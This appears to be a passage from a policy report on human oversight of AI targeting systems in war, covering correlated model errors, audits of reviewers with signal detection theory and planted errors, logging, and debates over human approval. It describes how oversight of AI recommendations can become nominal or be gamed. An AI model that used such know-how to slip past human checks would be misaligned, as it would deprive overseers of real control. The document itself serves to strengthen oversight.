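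Other researchers have also found that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found that they were about as correlated between leading models from different companies as between models from one company. Both found more shared errors among the more accurate models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI designed for grading, and found that the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one such system. Some of these errors may be cases on which human graders disagreed, so the true overlap could be smaller.

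These models judged written answers, so the correlation could be higher or lower for two systems that search for launchers in drone video. A force would have to measure that correlation on its own targets. Until it has, it shouldn't treat agreement between two models as two pieces of evidence, especially if both read the same file.

More AI advice can also affect the person who receives it. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made predictions with advice from one, three or five AIs. Three advisers raised accuracy from about 71 to 74 percent in a task about income and from 64 to 68 percent in one about dating, but five brought no further benefit. People with three advisers felt less autonomous, and one wrote, "If all three AIs disagreed, I changed my answer." Changing an answer for this reason is sensible when the advisers make different mistakes, but a reviewer could abandon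 a correct judgement about the lorry because three systems share the same error.

### What other checks would cost

A force could add at least four other checks, and each would bring in something that the original nomination may lack. No armed force has published how long they take. The times below are assumptions for a list of 1,000 fixed targets, meant only to show the scale:

| Check | Assumed work | Staff hours | Ten people on 12-hour shifts |
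|---|---|---:|---:|
| Automated comparison with public maps | 20 minutes on each of 200 flagged sites | 67 | Half a day |
| Separate imagery review | 30 minutes on every site | 500 | 4 days |
| Civilian-harm review | 2 hours on each of 300 sites near homes, schools or shops | 600 | 5 days |
| Red team | 3 people for 2 hours on each of 50 sites | 300 | 2.5 days |

The easiest check is to compare targets with public maps. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to do this with services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This would probably have worked at Minab. But the school was less than 100 yards from a real naval base, so a search of the surrounding area would have flagged the base too, and in a city it might flag nearly every target. An enemy could also add a false clinic to a public map. Failing to flag a civilian site is more dangerous,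 because many homes and small schools appear on no map, and a reviewer might take an empty result as proof that no civilians are there.

A separate imagery review can find what maps omit, such as a new wall or playground. But Albergotti's sources described reviewers asking for a computer comparison of old and new images only when they notice something odd. A comparison requested this way depends on the reviewers' own inspection, so it can't catch changes they overlooked. The software should compare images of every target, and specialists who haven't seen the database label should examine what it finds. Even then, overhead images may not show what people do inside a building.

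A civilian-harm team asks who lives and works around the target and at what times, so it consults sources that a targeteer may never open. This check takes the most staff time of any in the table. On the assumptions above, the one person left on Central Command's team would need 50 days to do the work that ten people could do in five days.

A red team is a group whose job is to argue that the plan is wrong. For the timber lorry, it would try to prove that the vehicle belonged to a sawmill. Its members therefore have a reason to look for evidence that everyone else has an incentive to ignore, but they need access to the original sources as well as the nomination file. They also can't argue about 1,000 targets, so someone has to choose the 50 they review, and it shouldn't be the staff who nominated the targets.

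None of the three human checks would suit a mobile launcher that may leave within minutes. For such targets, a force would have to rely on automatic map warnings and a reviewer with access to live video. For the fixed targets, all four checks together would take about 1,470 staff hours, or roughly four days for 30 people. That is a lot of work for the last week before a war, but staff could do most of it in peacetime and use the final days to look for changes since the last check.

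## How can an auditor tell real review from a formality?

A force that adds friction or a second reviewer still has to find out whether the change works. This is the job of an auditor, someone from outside the unit who examines how its people review recommendations. The easiest figure to obtain is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject, because a system that records approvals usually records refusals too. A high share is not necessarily a sign of vigilance, nor a low one of rubber-stamping.

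The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, gives a civilian example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Outside auditors found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The EDPS writes that this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about whether the officers judged for themselves. An auditor can't tell from this figure whether they did, because it doesn't show which recommendations were wrong.

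### Two reviewers who each reject 2 percent

Two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and each rejects 20:

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 18 | 2 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | 2 | 18 |
| Share of all recommendations rejected | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations let through | 82 | 98 |

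The second reviewer rejects 2 percent of the wrong recommendations and 2 percent of the right ones, the same result a person would get on average by rejecting one in 50 without reading them. The first reviewer can clearly tell wrong recommendations from right ones, but still lets 82 errors through. Neither reviewer has real control, which means stopping most wrong recommendations.

The rejection rate sets an upper limit on how many errors a reviewer can have stopped. Someone who rejects 20 items can't have stopped more than 20 errors, so if tests show that about 100 items are wrong, at least about 80 got through. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, treats an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as someone who isn't reviewing. That conclusion is fair over hundreds of items, but not over ten.

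A better measure is the rejection rate for wrong recommendations minus the rate for correct ones. The first reviewer scores 17.8 percentage points and the second scores 0, while a perfect reviewer would score 100. The measure is easy to calculate, but it mixes the ability to recognise errors with the willingness to reject recommendations. A third reviewer who rejects 59 percent of wrong recommendations and 41 percent of correct ones scores 18 points, almost the same as the first, but rejects 369 correct recommendations.

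### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory can distinguish real review from a formality. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who supervise AI. The theory assumes that each recommendation arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong recommendations arouse more on average, but a wrong one can arouse little if a lorry looks very like a launcher, and a right one can arouse a lot if a real launcher looks odd. A graph of suspicion for right and wrong recommendations would therefore show two overlapping bell curves. The reviewer rejects every recommendation that arouses more suspicion than some threshold.

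The sensitivity index, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and the reviewer can't tell right from wrong.

An auditor can calculate d′ from the two rejection rates. The first reviewer rejects 18 percent of wrong items, which puts the threshold 0.92 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for wrong items, because 18 percent of a bell curve lies above that point. The reviewer also rejects 0.22 percent of right items, which puts the same threshold 2.85 standard deviations above the centre of the curve for right items. The distance between the centres, d′, is therefore 2.85 − 0.92 = 1.93. The second reviewer's threshold is 2.05 standard deviations above both centres, so d′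 is 0. The third reviewer's d′ is a little under 0.5.

A d′ of 1.93 is fairly good, so the first reviewer's main problem is the threshold. On these figures, this reviewer rejects an item only if it is at least about 80 percent likely to be wrong. The same person could stop far more errors by acting on weaker suspicions:

| Rejects an item if the chance that it is wrong is above | Wrong items stopped (of 100) | Right items rejected (of 900) |
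|---|---:|---:|
| About 80% (the first reviewer) | 18 | 2 |
| 50% | 43 | 16 |
| 20% | 71 | 75 |

The best threshold depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) sets out. If striking a lorry by mistake is much worse than letting a launcher escape, the reviewer should reject on a fairly weak suspicion. An auditor who finds a good d′ and a high threshold for rejecting should discuss priorities with the commander before paying for more training.

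The index assumes two bell curves of equal width, and it can be unreliable when rejections are rare. For example, if the first reviewer had rejected four correct items instead of two, d′ would have been 1.70. An auditor should therefore also report the raw counts.

Real people often score much lower. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 41,000 decisions from fields such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting faked videos. When the AI contradicted people's first answer, they switched to its answer 34 percent of the time if it was right and 20 percent if it was wrong. By the calculation above, these pooled figures give a d′ of about 0.4.

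Berger and colleagues also simulated a different arrangement, in which a person and the AI judge separately and a second person settles disagreements. Overall accuracy rose by about 4.5 percentage points because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, but accuracy in the cases where the AI was wrong fell by about 12 points. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would approve the change without noticing that it let through more of the AI's errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly warns that figures for accuracy and agreement can hide a shift in how much evidence people require before they decide.

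### Planted errors in exercises

All these measures require the auditor to know which recommendations were wrong. Exercises with planted errors provide that knowledge.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, gives a procedure that would carry over quite well to targeting. Its first steps are to establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy and introduce one known change. Exercise staff could take the file on a sawmill that a patrol has visited, label one of its lorries a missile launcher and leave the footage of a crane loading timber in the camera archive. Because there is only one change, the auditor can tell from a reviewer's reasons whether they found the planted fault or objected to something else.

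Reviewers must have access to the evidence that would reveal an error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes whether the person in charge can access a clue from whether they can detect it. If reviewers don't realise that a supposed launcher is a lorry because their accounts can't open the archived footage, the force has to change the access rights. If they watch the footage and still see a launcher, they need training or better pictures.

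A good set of planted errors covers the known types of error, such as an outdated database entry, a summary that turns hearsay into fact, or one source that appears on three screens. It should also include omissions. For example, exercise staff can remove the yellow box around a real launcher in the video to see whether anyone looks at the unmarked areas. The queue must also contain plenty of correct recommendations.

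Results from an exercise held in calm conditions may not hold in war. The exercise has to reproduce the queue length, the deadlines, the interruptions and the tiredness of a long shift, because each of these can lead reviewers to skip the check that would have exposed the error. Mysyshyn told the September hearing that tests should include realistic time pressure and examine whether operators can interrupt the system, according to Military Times.

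The auditor can also run the exercise at several speeds. If a cell catches 45 of 50 planted errors when it reviews 10 targets an hour, 30 when it reviews 30 and 12 when it reviews 60, the commander learns roughly at what speed approval becomes a formality. These figures are invented, but an armed force could obtain real ones before its next campaign.

The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which airports use to test screeners during live work. It adds fictional weapons to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable moments, and screeners immediately learn whether they caught them. This keeps them alert when real threats are rare. In a live targeting queue, however, approving a fake target could lead to a real strike. A force would need a lock that stops fake targets well before they reach a weapon, and should probably show that the lock works in exercises first.

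### Why 59 catches in a row

An auditor may want to claim that a cell misses fewer than 5 percent of errors. If it missed 5 percent, it would catch each error with probability 0.95, and the chance of catching n in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For 58 errors this is 5.1 percent, and for 59 it is 4.8 percent. So 59 is the shortest unbroken run that lets the auditor rule out a miss rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence.

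Short tests prove little. At 95 percent confidence, a cell that catches ten errors out of ten could still be missing as many as 26 percent. Showing that it misses fewer than 5 percent takes 59 catches in a row, or 93 tests if it misses one. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 percent takes 299 catches in a row.

Far fewer errors are enough to identify a bad cell. A cell with a true miss rate of 5 percent would miss three or more out of ten errors in only about one test in 90. A cell that misses that many almost certainly has a problem, and its commander needn't wait for the results on the other 49 errors.

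The 59 errors must also differ in kind. A cell that has learned to spot one mislabelled lorry will catch the next 58, and the auditor will learn nothing about how it handles schools. The errors must also be fairly rare, or reviewers will be more alert than usual. If one item in 20 is wrong, the exercise needs 1,180 recommendations. At six minutes each, that is 118 hours of work, or about 12 hours for each of ten reviewers. Each reviewer would see only about six errors, so the auditor could judge the cell as a whole but might not notice one member who misses nearly everything.

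### Criteria from civilian oversight

Because such tests are expensive, organisations are likely to prefer checklists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare the two for the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems. A checklist might confirm that the system has a stop button and that someone has warned the operator about automation bias, while an empirical test would show whether operators detect and override bad outputs. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for instance by testing where a checklist gives no clear result. They also warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible one.

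The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) calls oversight meaningful if a person's involvement improves the decisions, and effective if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. Auditors should examine how far operators depend on the system, whether they form a judgement before or after seeing its output, whether the interface and the time allowed let them intervene, and whether the organisation encourages them to challenge the system. The EDPS's criteria apply to a targeting cell with little change, though a military auditor would need clearance to see the evidence.

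Two of its cases show why the last criterion matters. Australian officials processed automated demands for welfare debts without proper review because managers set volume targets. In Poland, job centre advisers could formally override a system that sorted unemployed people into categories, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides. An auditor who saw few overrides there might have concluded that the advisers noticed nothing wrong, when some may have noticed problems and kept quiet.

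Recording reviewers' first judgments before they see the system's answer helps an auditor tell whether they miss errors or notice them and approve anyway. An officer who first chooses "other vehicle" and then approves a strike on a "launcher" may have had good reasons to change her mind. But if this happens often with planted errors, reviewers are recognising mistakes and not stopping them, and more training in image analysis won't help. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight" and recommends checking afterwards whether reviewers could have changed outcomes.

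### What the logs must keep

Planted errors show how a cell performs in an exercise. To learn what happened in a real operation, the auditor needs logs that record more than the approver's name and the time of approval.

| What the log keeps | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| The screen as the reviewer saw it, with labels, scores and the version of the model | Whether signs of the mistake were visible | Whether the reviewer noticed them |
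| Items that the software held but did not display, and the filter that hid them | Whether footage of the crane existed | Evidence that no sensor or person collected |
| Time from opening an item to deciding | Reviews too short for the required checks | Whether a long review was careful |
| Sources opened | Whether anyone went beyond the summary | Whether they understood what they read |
| Settings changed, by whom and when | A lowered cut-off or a bypassed step | Shortcuts outside the software, such as shared logins |
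| First judgment and reasons for each approval or refusal | Which facts the reviewer claimed to rely on | Whether those were the real reasons |

The second row is the hardest to keep, because a force can't copy every hidden frame from hundreds of feeds. It could store a reference to each item and the filter settings at that moment, as long as it keeps the originals. The log should also preserve the recommendation. Chapa told the September hearing that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system produced a particular output, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time anyone investigates.

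*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known remedies for rubber-stamping, including written reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and audits of a sample of the cases in which the person agreed with the machine. An auditor could draw approvals at random and have specialists who don't know the outcome review the original sources. The sample has to be large, because if 1 percent of approvals were wrong, a sample of 50 would contain none of them about 60 percent of the time. The check also comes after the strike, a limit the EDPS notes for sampling in general, so it can only prevent later mistakes.

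An article on The Cove proposes a shorter military record. After an AI-derived strike, the unit would record the model, its confidence score, the evidence used for verification and any doubts about the training data. A legal officer would also ask whether the target is lawful on evidence the force holds independently of the AI, and an auditor could later check the answer. But the record would not show what the software hid or how long anyone spent reviewing the evidence, so it would document the machine's part better than the reviewer's. The article says published Australian doctrine doesn't yet set a standard for such decisions.

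### How staff adapt to being measured

People who know how an auditor will judge them can improve the figures without improving the review. If the auditor counts minutes, a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else. If the auditor counts opened sources, the reviewer can click through them all. A unit that needs more refusals can reject a few doubtful targets it never wanted. None of this requires dishonesty, since a tired officer may believe that opening the video counts as checking it.

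Planted errors are harder to game, but they can still mislead an auditor. Reviewers may recognise test files because they are tidier than real ones, or warn the next shift that an exercise is under way. They may also become so suspicious that they reject many good targets, so the auditor must count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. Someone outside the unit should write the errors and change them often. The EDPS discusses a proposal to rotate auditors so that they don't grow too close to the people they examine.

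*Known Good, Known Bad* compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit, and an auditor could adapt that comparison. One group of reviewers could receive the normal briefing and another a warning that some files contain errors. If the warned group catches 80 percent of the errors and the other group 30 percent, the staff have the skill to find the errors but don't normally use it. If both groups catch 30 percent, they probably lack the information, time or skill.

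Commanders can still spoil the test by punishing every miss, because staff would have good reason to hide near misses. Near misses are among the few errors in real operations that an auditor can study before anyone dies. Results for a whole cell, rather than for each person, are usually enough to decide whether to slow the queue or change the screen.

### What armed forces can reconstruct today

Public evidence suggests existing records fall well short of this. On 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find targets. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from a parked car. The US military later accepted that it had killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence.

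Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, examined whether AI had contributed to the civilian's death. A military spokesperson first said that a comprehensive internal investigation had found no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting. The spokesperson then said of Moore's remarks, "We have no way of knowing whether this strike is one of the 85".

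The second answer undermines the first, since "no indication" means little if the records couldn't have contained one. Maven may still hold a log that nobody connected to the casualty file, or that the spokesperson couldn't see. But two years after the strike, the military could not tell the public whether AI had played a part, let alone what the reviewer saw or how long the review took.

A military's investigations of civilian deaths aren't designed to show whether human review was real. Airwars has read hundreds of these assessments and reports that they mainly aim to establish whether civilians were harmed, and that none so far has examined the technology used to choose the target. They also begin with a report of harm, so they miss wrong strikes that nobody reported and wrong recommendations that a reviewer stopped. An auditor needs to count both to calculate what share of wrong recommendations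 reviewers catch.

An auditor in Britain would have even fewer records to work with. According to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools* (2026), a review for the ministry found that it has no central register of civilian harm, and no formal system for tracking such harm or procedure for investigating it. Overton's *Autonomous military targeting* (November 2026) still criticised the ministry for failing to record such harm.

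A determined inquiry can recover more. The inquiry into the Minab strike, for example, found the analyst's note from 2019. But it is unclear whether any log records how long anyone spent confirming what was on the site.

Part of the gap would be easy to close. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, has created a standard label for intelligence that AI helped to produce. If that label stayed with each target file and investigators copied it into their casualty assessments, the military could at least answer the question that al-Rawi's case raised. Investigators would still need the rest of the log to learn whether a person had really checked the target.

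## Should a person have to approve each decision?

Better logs would show whether somebody checked a target properly, but not whether a person should have to approve every strike. Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a hurried approval is worth little. Some want to improve the approval step, and others want people to decide earlier, by setting rules. A third group expects machines to take over in fast combat, while campaigners want to restrict the systems.

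### Keep approval, but redesign it

Summers (2026) argues in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Western armed forces cannot keep their present form of review at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Summers also calculated the average of 86 seconds per targeting decision in this War on the Rocks article.

Summers's best argument is that some questions can't be settled by a fixed rule. A lawful strike can still split a coalition or lead local people to stop helping the force. That risk depends on the politics at the time, so a commander can't account for it in a threshold set months earlier. Summers also thinks restraint gives democracies a strategic advantage, because it holds alliances together and sustains public support for a war.

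Summers would use AI to improve the review itself. Software could find relevant precedents or warn that a strike might offend an ally. It could also act as a "live red team" that tests each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. He accepts that governments would almost certainly have to trust the technology more than they would like.

This seems unlikely to preserve a real decision on every target. Suppose the red team flags problems with 50 of 1,000 targets and the staff spend half an hour on each of those. That takes 25 hours, which a headquarters can manage. Reviewing the other 950 as carefully would take another 475 hours, so they will probably get a quick signature because the software flagged no problems. This division of effort may well be better than 1,000 hurried reviews, but it supports choosing carefully which decisions people make rather than having them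 approve each strike.

Redesigning the screen also does not change the reviewer's incentives. Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* that incentives, automation bias, opaque software and political resistance to accountability undermine existing oversight, even though it nominally meets the requirement for a human in the loop.

Davidovic (2022) points out in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that developers test the operator and the machine together. If the pair performs badly because operators distrust correct labels, the developers change the display or the training until operators accept the labels.

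She imagines software that recognises legitimate targets better than people do. During testing, staff hesitate whenever a real target stands next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers remove the misleading object from the display, the staff accept more correct labels, and the test scores improve. But in the field, the object might be a real school bus, and the reviewer would no longer see it. Developers could catch this by planting errors in the test. Otherwise, an honest effort to make the system more accurate could leave the reviewer with only nominal control.

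### Decide earlier, through rules

A commander could forbid strikes on any building until someone has examined an image of it less than 30 days old. That one decision would cover all 1,000 targets on a list and would still apply when the reviewers are tired. If the targeting staff at Minab relied on imagery about seven years old, the rule would have stopped the strike until someone examined a recent image.

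Ingvild Bode argues for looking at a system's whole life, from design to use. In notes for a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) argues that having a person present when a force uses a system does not guarantee human judgment. She recommends giving users ways to challenge the system's outputs and pass their concerns to the people who built or approved it. She also recommends keeping consistent records so that knowledge and warnings travel up and down the chain of command.

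Minab illustrates Bode's point. A working channel between the analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 and the target database would have done more to protect the school than another approval in 2026. She wants people at earlier stages to make the final approval meaningful, not to replace it.

Davidovic goes further, using the example of CODE, an American project in which one person supervises a group of drones. In a search-and-destroy mission, that person draws a box around the search area, confirms each target and accepts the plan of attack. She sees no significant moral difference between using data to pick one target and using equally good data to draw a box and describe the targets inside it. If the system works at least as well without the later confirmation, she doubts there is a moral reason to require it.

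Describing targets in advance may not be as good as having a person confirm each one. A person who confirms a target sees that particular vehicle or building, but a person who writes a description has to predict everything that might match it. In the ICRC's example, a bus carries soldiers in the morning and civilians in the afternoon, yet fits the same description all day. Rules can cover only the differences that somebody thought of and that the system can detect.

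The way a force uses a system can also undo careful design. According to Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, the difficulty with decision support lies less in its design or initial assessment than in its use during targeting, where the volume of data changes the speed and scale of the work. Software that passed its legal review at 50 targets a day may be unsafe at 1,000. Commanders can also loosen the rules when a war begins, as the Israeli army reportedly did with Lavender, so control through rules must include a rule about who may change them.

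### Let machines decide more

Hill and Gerras doubt that any form of human approval will survive high-intensity war. In their account, supporters of combining people and AI argue that each has abilities the other lacks, that the two sets of abilities together are greater than either alone, and that the combination will therefore perform better. Hill and Gerras reject that conclusion because the quality of a decision also depends on the conditions in which someone makes it.

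Critics of requiring a person to approve each decision object mainly to the delay. If hundreds of sensors and drones act together, a late approval makes the next recommendation out of date, and the delays build up. Overloaded officers then fall back on the shortcuts described earlier, such as approving targets in bundles, and the force loses both the machine's speed and the person's judgment.

Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to take account of risks to people could make more compassionate choices than a person using software designed only for decision support. The comparison is unfair because the person's software could be designed to consider those risks too. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when an algorithm had selected them. If reviewers saw AI-selected targets in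 the same way, requiring their approval might lead to less mercy than its supporters expect, though a finding about hiring may not apply to bombing.

The larger problem with the argument is that a weak human check can still be better than none. Suppose a system makes 20 wrong recommendations in every 1,000 and hurried reviewers catch four of them. Their control is mostly nominal, but removing them would add four wrong strikes. Whether the time saved would justify those strikes depends, as with friction, on what the force would lose by waiting.

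The Pentagon is organising for more automation. Keating reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee the use of drones and AI, though this does not by itself mean that fewer people will approve strikes.

### Slow or restrict the systems

Campaigners question whether people should have to keep up with the machine. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) calls for legally binding national and international rules, which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, has long sought. These rules would require clear human responsibility for every targeting decision, legal and ethical review before deployment, proof that a system is reliable, and strict limits on where, when and how forces may use it.

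Hehir's most original argument is about scale. The law requires commanders to weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately against its military advantage. She asks what happens when a force carries out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day. If each strike could be expected to kill two civilians, 100 strikes would kill about 200 and 1,000 would kill about 2,000. Limiting the number of strikes would reduce the total, but better review of each target would not, because none of the strikes is a mistake.

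Hehir writes that the United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State. She also describes targeting interfaces that resemble video games, with point systems that award units more weapons. A force could abolish these rewards without waiting for a treaty or losing useful information.

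Other campaigners share her alarm. Airwars and the AI Now Institute write in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* that human oversight and accountability are "steadily disappearing". They use a fictional attack as their example, which explains the technology clearly but can't show how fast oversight is declining.

A country may restrict itself while its enemy does not. Summers regards this worry as incomplete but not necessarily wrong. Arquilla (2026) gives campaigners a partial answer in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, arguing that strategic air power failed against Iran even with help from AI. If so, hitting more targets sooner achieved less than its supporters had hoped. But one war can't show that speed is useless, and a force that lost its air defences because it reacted slowly would conclude that speed matters.

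Hehir's remedy also does not match her examples. Much of the harm she describes involves decision support, but the binding rules she asks for concern autonomous weapons.

### What air defence shows

Air defence is the hardest case for individual approval. Suppose a ship's radar detects ten missiles 30 kilometres away, flying towards the ship at 300 metres a second. They will hit in 100 seconds. An officer who approves each shot in turn has less than ten seconds per missile, because the ship's interceptors also need time to reach their targets.

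The American navy's Aegis system, which dates from the 1970s, lets commanders make decisions beforehand. According to Davidovic, it can search for, track and engage more than 100 targets at once, and it has four levels of autonomy. The commander selects "doctrines", which set how the system should respond to different kinds of threat. A captain might, for example, let Aegis fire by itself at fast objects flying just above the water but require a person's approval for anything that could be an aircraft. The settings can change depending on the waters the ship is in.

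This works because the rule uses facts that radar can measure and that separate missiles from civilians. No airliner flies ten metres above the sea at 300 metres a second. Such a clear distinction is rare on land. A rule that allows strikes on "naval facilities" depends on a database entry, and the entry for Minab was wrong.

On the Vincennes, which also had Aegis, the crew had the final say and overrode correct data. A doctrine of holding fire on any climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code could have saved the people on the airliner. It would also have carried a risk, since a hostile aircraft can send a false code. But a captain can weigh that risk more calmly in port than during a fight, which is probably the best argument for setting rules in advance.

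People should still have a role in these decisions. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles approaching. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, refused to report the attack as confirmed, reasoning that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. The system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts. Someone could have written this reasoning into a rule beforehand, but Petrov applied it without one. He also had only one alert to consider, so his situation was very different from that of an officer with hundreds of targets waiting.

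The American Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 make a third case, because they followed a wrong classification:

| Case | System's output | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Right | Overrode it | 290 people died |
| Petrov, 1983 | Wrong | Overrode it | The false alarm went no further |
| Patriot crews, 2003 | Wrong | Followed it | Three airmen died |

The table has no row for crews who followed a correct output, because people rarely write about them. These crews are probably by far the largest group, so famous cases can't show how often human discretion helps.

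Suppose a crew overrides half of the system's wrong outputs and 5 percent of its right ones. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, then in 10,000 cases the crew corrects 50 errors and introduces 495. At those rates, overrides reduce the total number of errors only when the system is wrong more than about 9 percent of the time. The total isn't enough to decide how much discretion a crew should have, because a wrong shot and a missed missile do different amounts of harm. But the example shows that the right amount depends on how good the particular machine and crew are.

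### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Even a useless approval provides somebody to blame. Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside it, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest person. One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions that automation had given them little chance to practise. They made fatal mistakes, but much of the public discussion overlooked how the design of the system had contributed to them.

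A reviewer with 20 seconds per target is in a worse position than those pilots, who at least had control of the aircraft. The approval carries the reviewer's name but not the names of the people who set the pace, maintained the database and wrote the software.

Military doctrine places responsibility above the reviewer. In Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer who works with AI, cites an Army manual that makes commanders the final authority for approving targeting activities and acceptable risk. He writes that machines "do not inherit command responsibility". *Regulating military use of AI*, from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, likewise holds that only people can be accountable. This is true, but it doesn't settle which people should be accountable. A commander who approves a strike based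 on a false database entry may have had no better chance of spotting the mistake than the reviewer.

None of the writers discussed here gives a full division of responsibility, but their positions imply something like this:

| Position | Reviewer | Commander | Data owner | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned approval | Missing an error that the screen made visible | Setting a pace that allows real review | False entries that reviewers had no way to check | Checks that don't perform as promised |
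| Rules set in advance | Applying the rules and reporting problems | The content of the rules and any loosening of them | Keeping the facts behind the rules current | Performance within the tested limits |
| Machines decide more | Little or nothing | Switching the system on in the wrong conditions | Errors that nobody will catch later | Much more, since the software makes the choice |
| Restricted use | The same as under redesigned approval, with more time | Any use outside the limits | Proving the data sound before deployment | Proving reliability before deployment |

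If commanders rely on rules set in advance or let machines decide more, responsibility moves away from the reviewer. This makes practical sense in a case like Minab, where a named person with a duty to act on the 2019 note could have corrected the database in an afternoon. Punishing the last reviewer would not have corrected it. *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle* finds that the international debate still focuses on people at the point of use. It suggests that new or updated laws may be needed to identify decision-makers at earlier stages and hold them accountable.

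If four parties share responsibility for a mistake, each can blame the other three. Palantir has already said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data, and a data owner could reply that updating records was not meant to replace a check before the strike. A force would have to settle these duties in contracts and orders before the war, including who must look for old or contradictory intelligence. If machines decide more, the supplier's share is the hardest to enforce, because the military may have changed the settings or used the software in conditions that the contract did not cover.

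Having a person approve each decision has some value for accountability, even when it does little for accuracy, because it gives investigators someone to question. But a signed rule or a dated database entry can also give them someone to question, and that person may be one who could have prevented the strike.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Much of this disagreement is about facts that could be tested. An armed force could record a few thousand radar tracks, including airliners, and test three arrangements on them: a crew that approves each shot, a crew that sets doctrines in advance, and the system alone. It could then count the wrong shots and the missiles missed under each. The same method would work for target lists, with errors planted in the lists and people reviewing them at several speeds. Summers would have to concede part of his argument if his red team left reviewers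 no better at catching errors. Hill and Gerras would have to do the same if people still improved the outcome at the highest speed.

Whether speed wins wars is also a factual question, but it is hard to test because nobody can rerun a war under different conditions. The effect of restrictions on rival states is equally hard to test. People who agree about the results of every experiment could still disagree about both questions for decades.

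Perfect data would not settle other disagreements. Suppose a system acting alone wrongly kills 10 people in a campaign, while the same system with human approval wrongly kills 15. Davidovic held in 2022 that any moral difference comes from what works better, so she should prefer the system acting alone. Someone who thinks a machine should never decide to kill a person would still want human approval and would accept the five additional deaths. That is a lot to accept, but no experiment can show that the choice is mistaken.

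Every threshold and time limit a commander sets involves another value judgement, about how to weigh a lost target against a dead civilian. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reports that Davidovic now criticises "vague calls" for human control and wants a clear account of the purposes, types and targets of human involvement. This would help, because an officer who can neither catch errors nor take responsibility serves little purpose, and those two jobs require different powers.

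In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs), Elke Schwarz asks whether what states are doing now is likely to lead to a more violent future, rather than what would make their weapons legally compliant. By her standard, a system could pass every accuracy test and still be a bad thing to build if it made strikes so easy that governments ordered many more of them.
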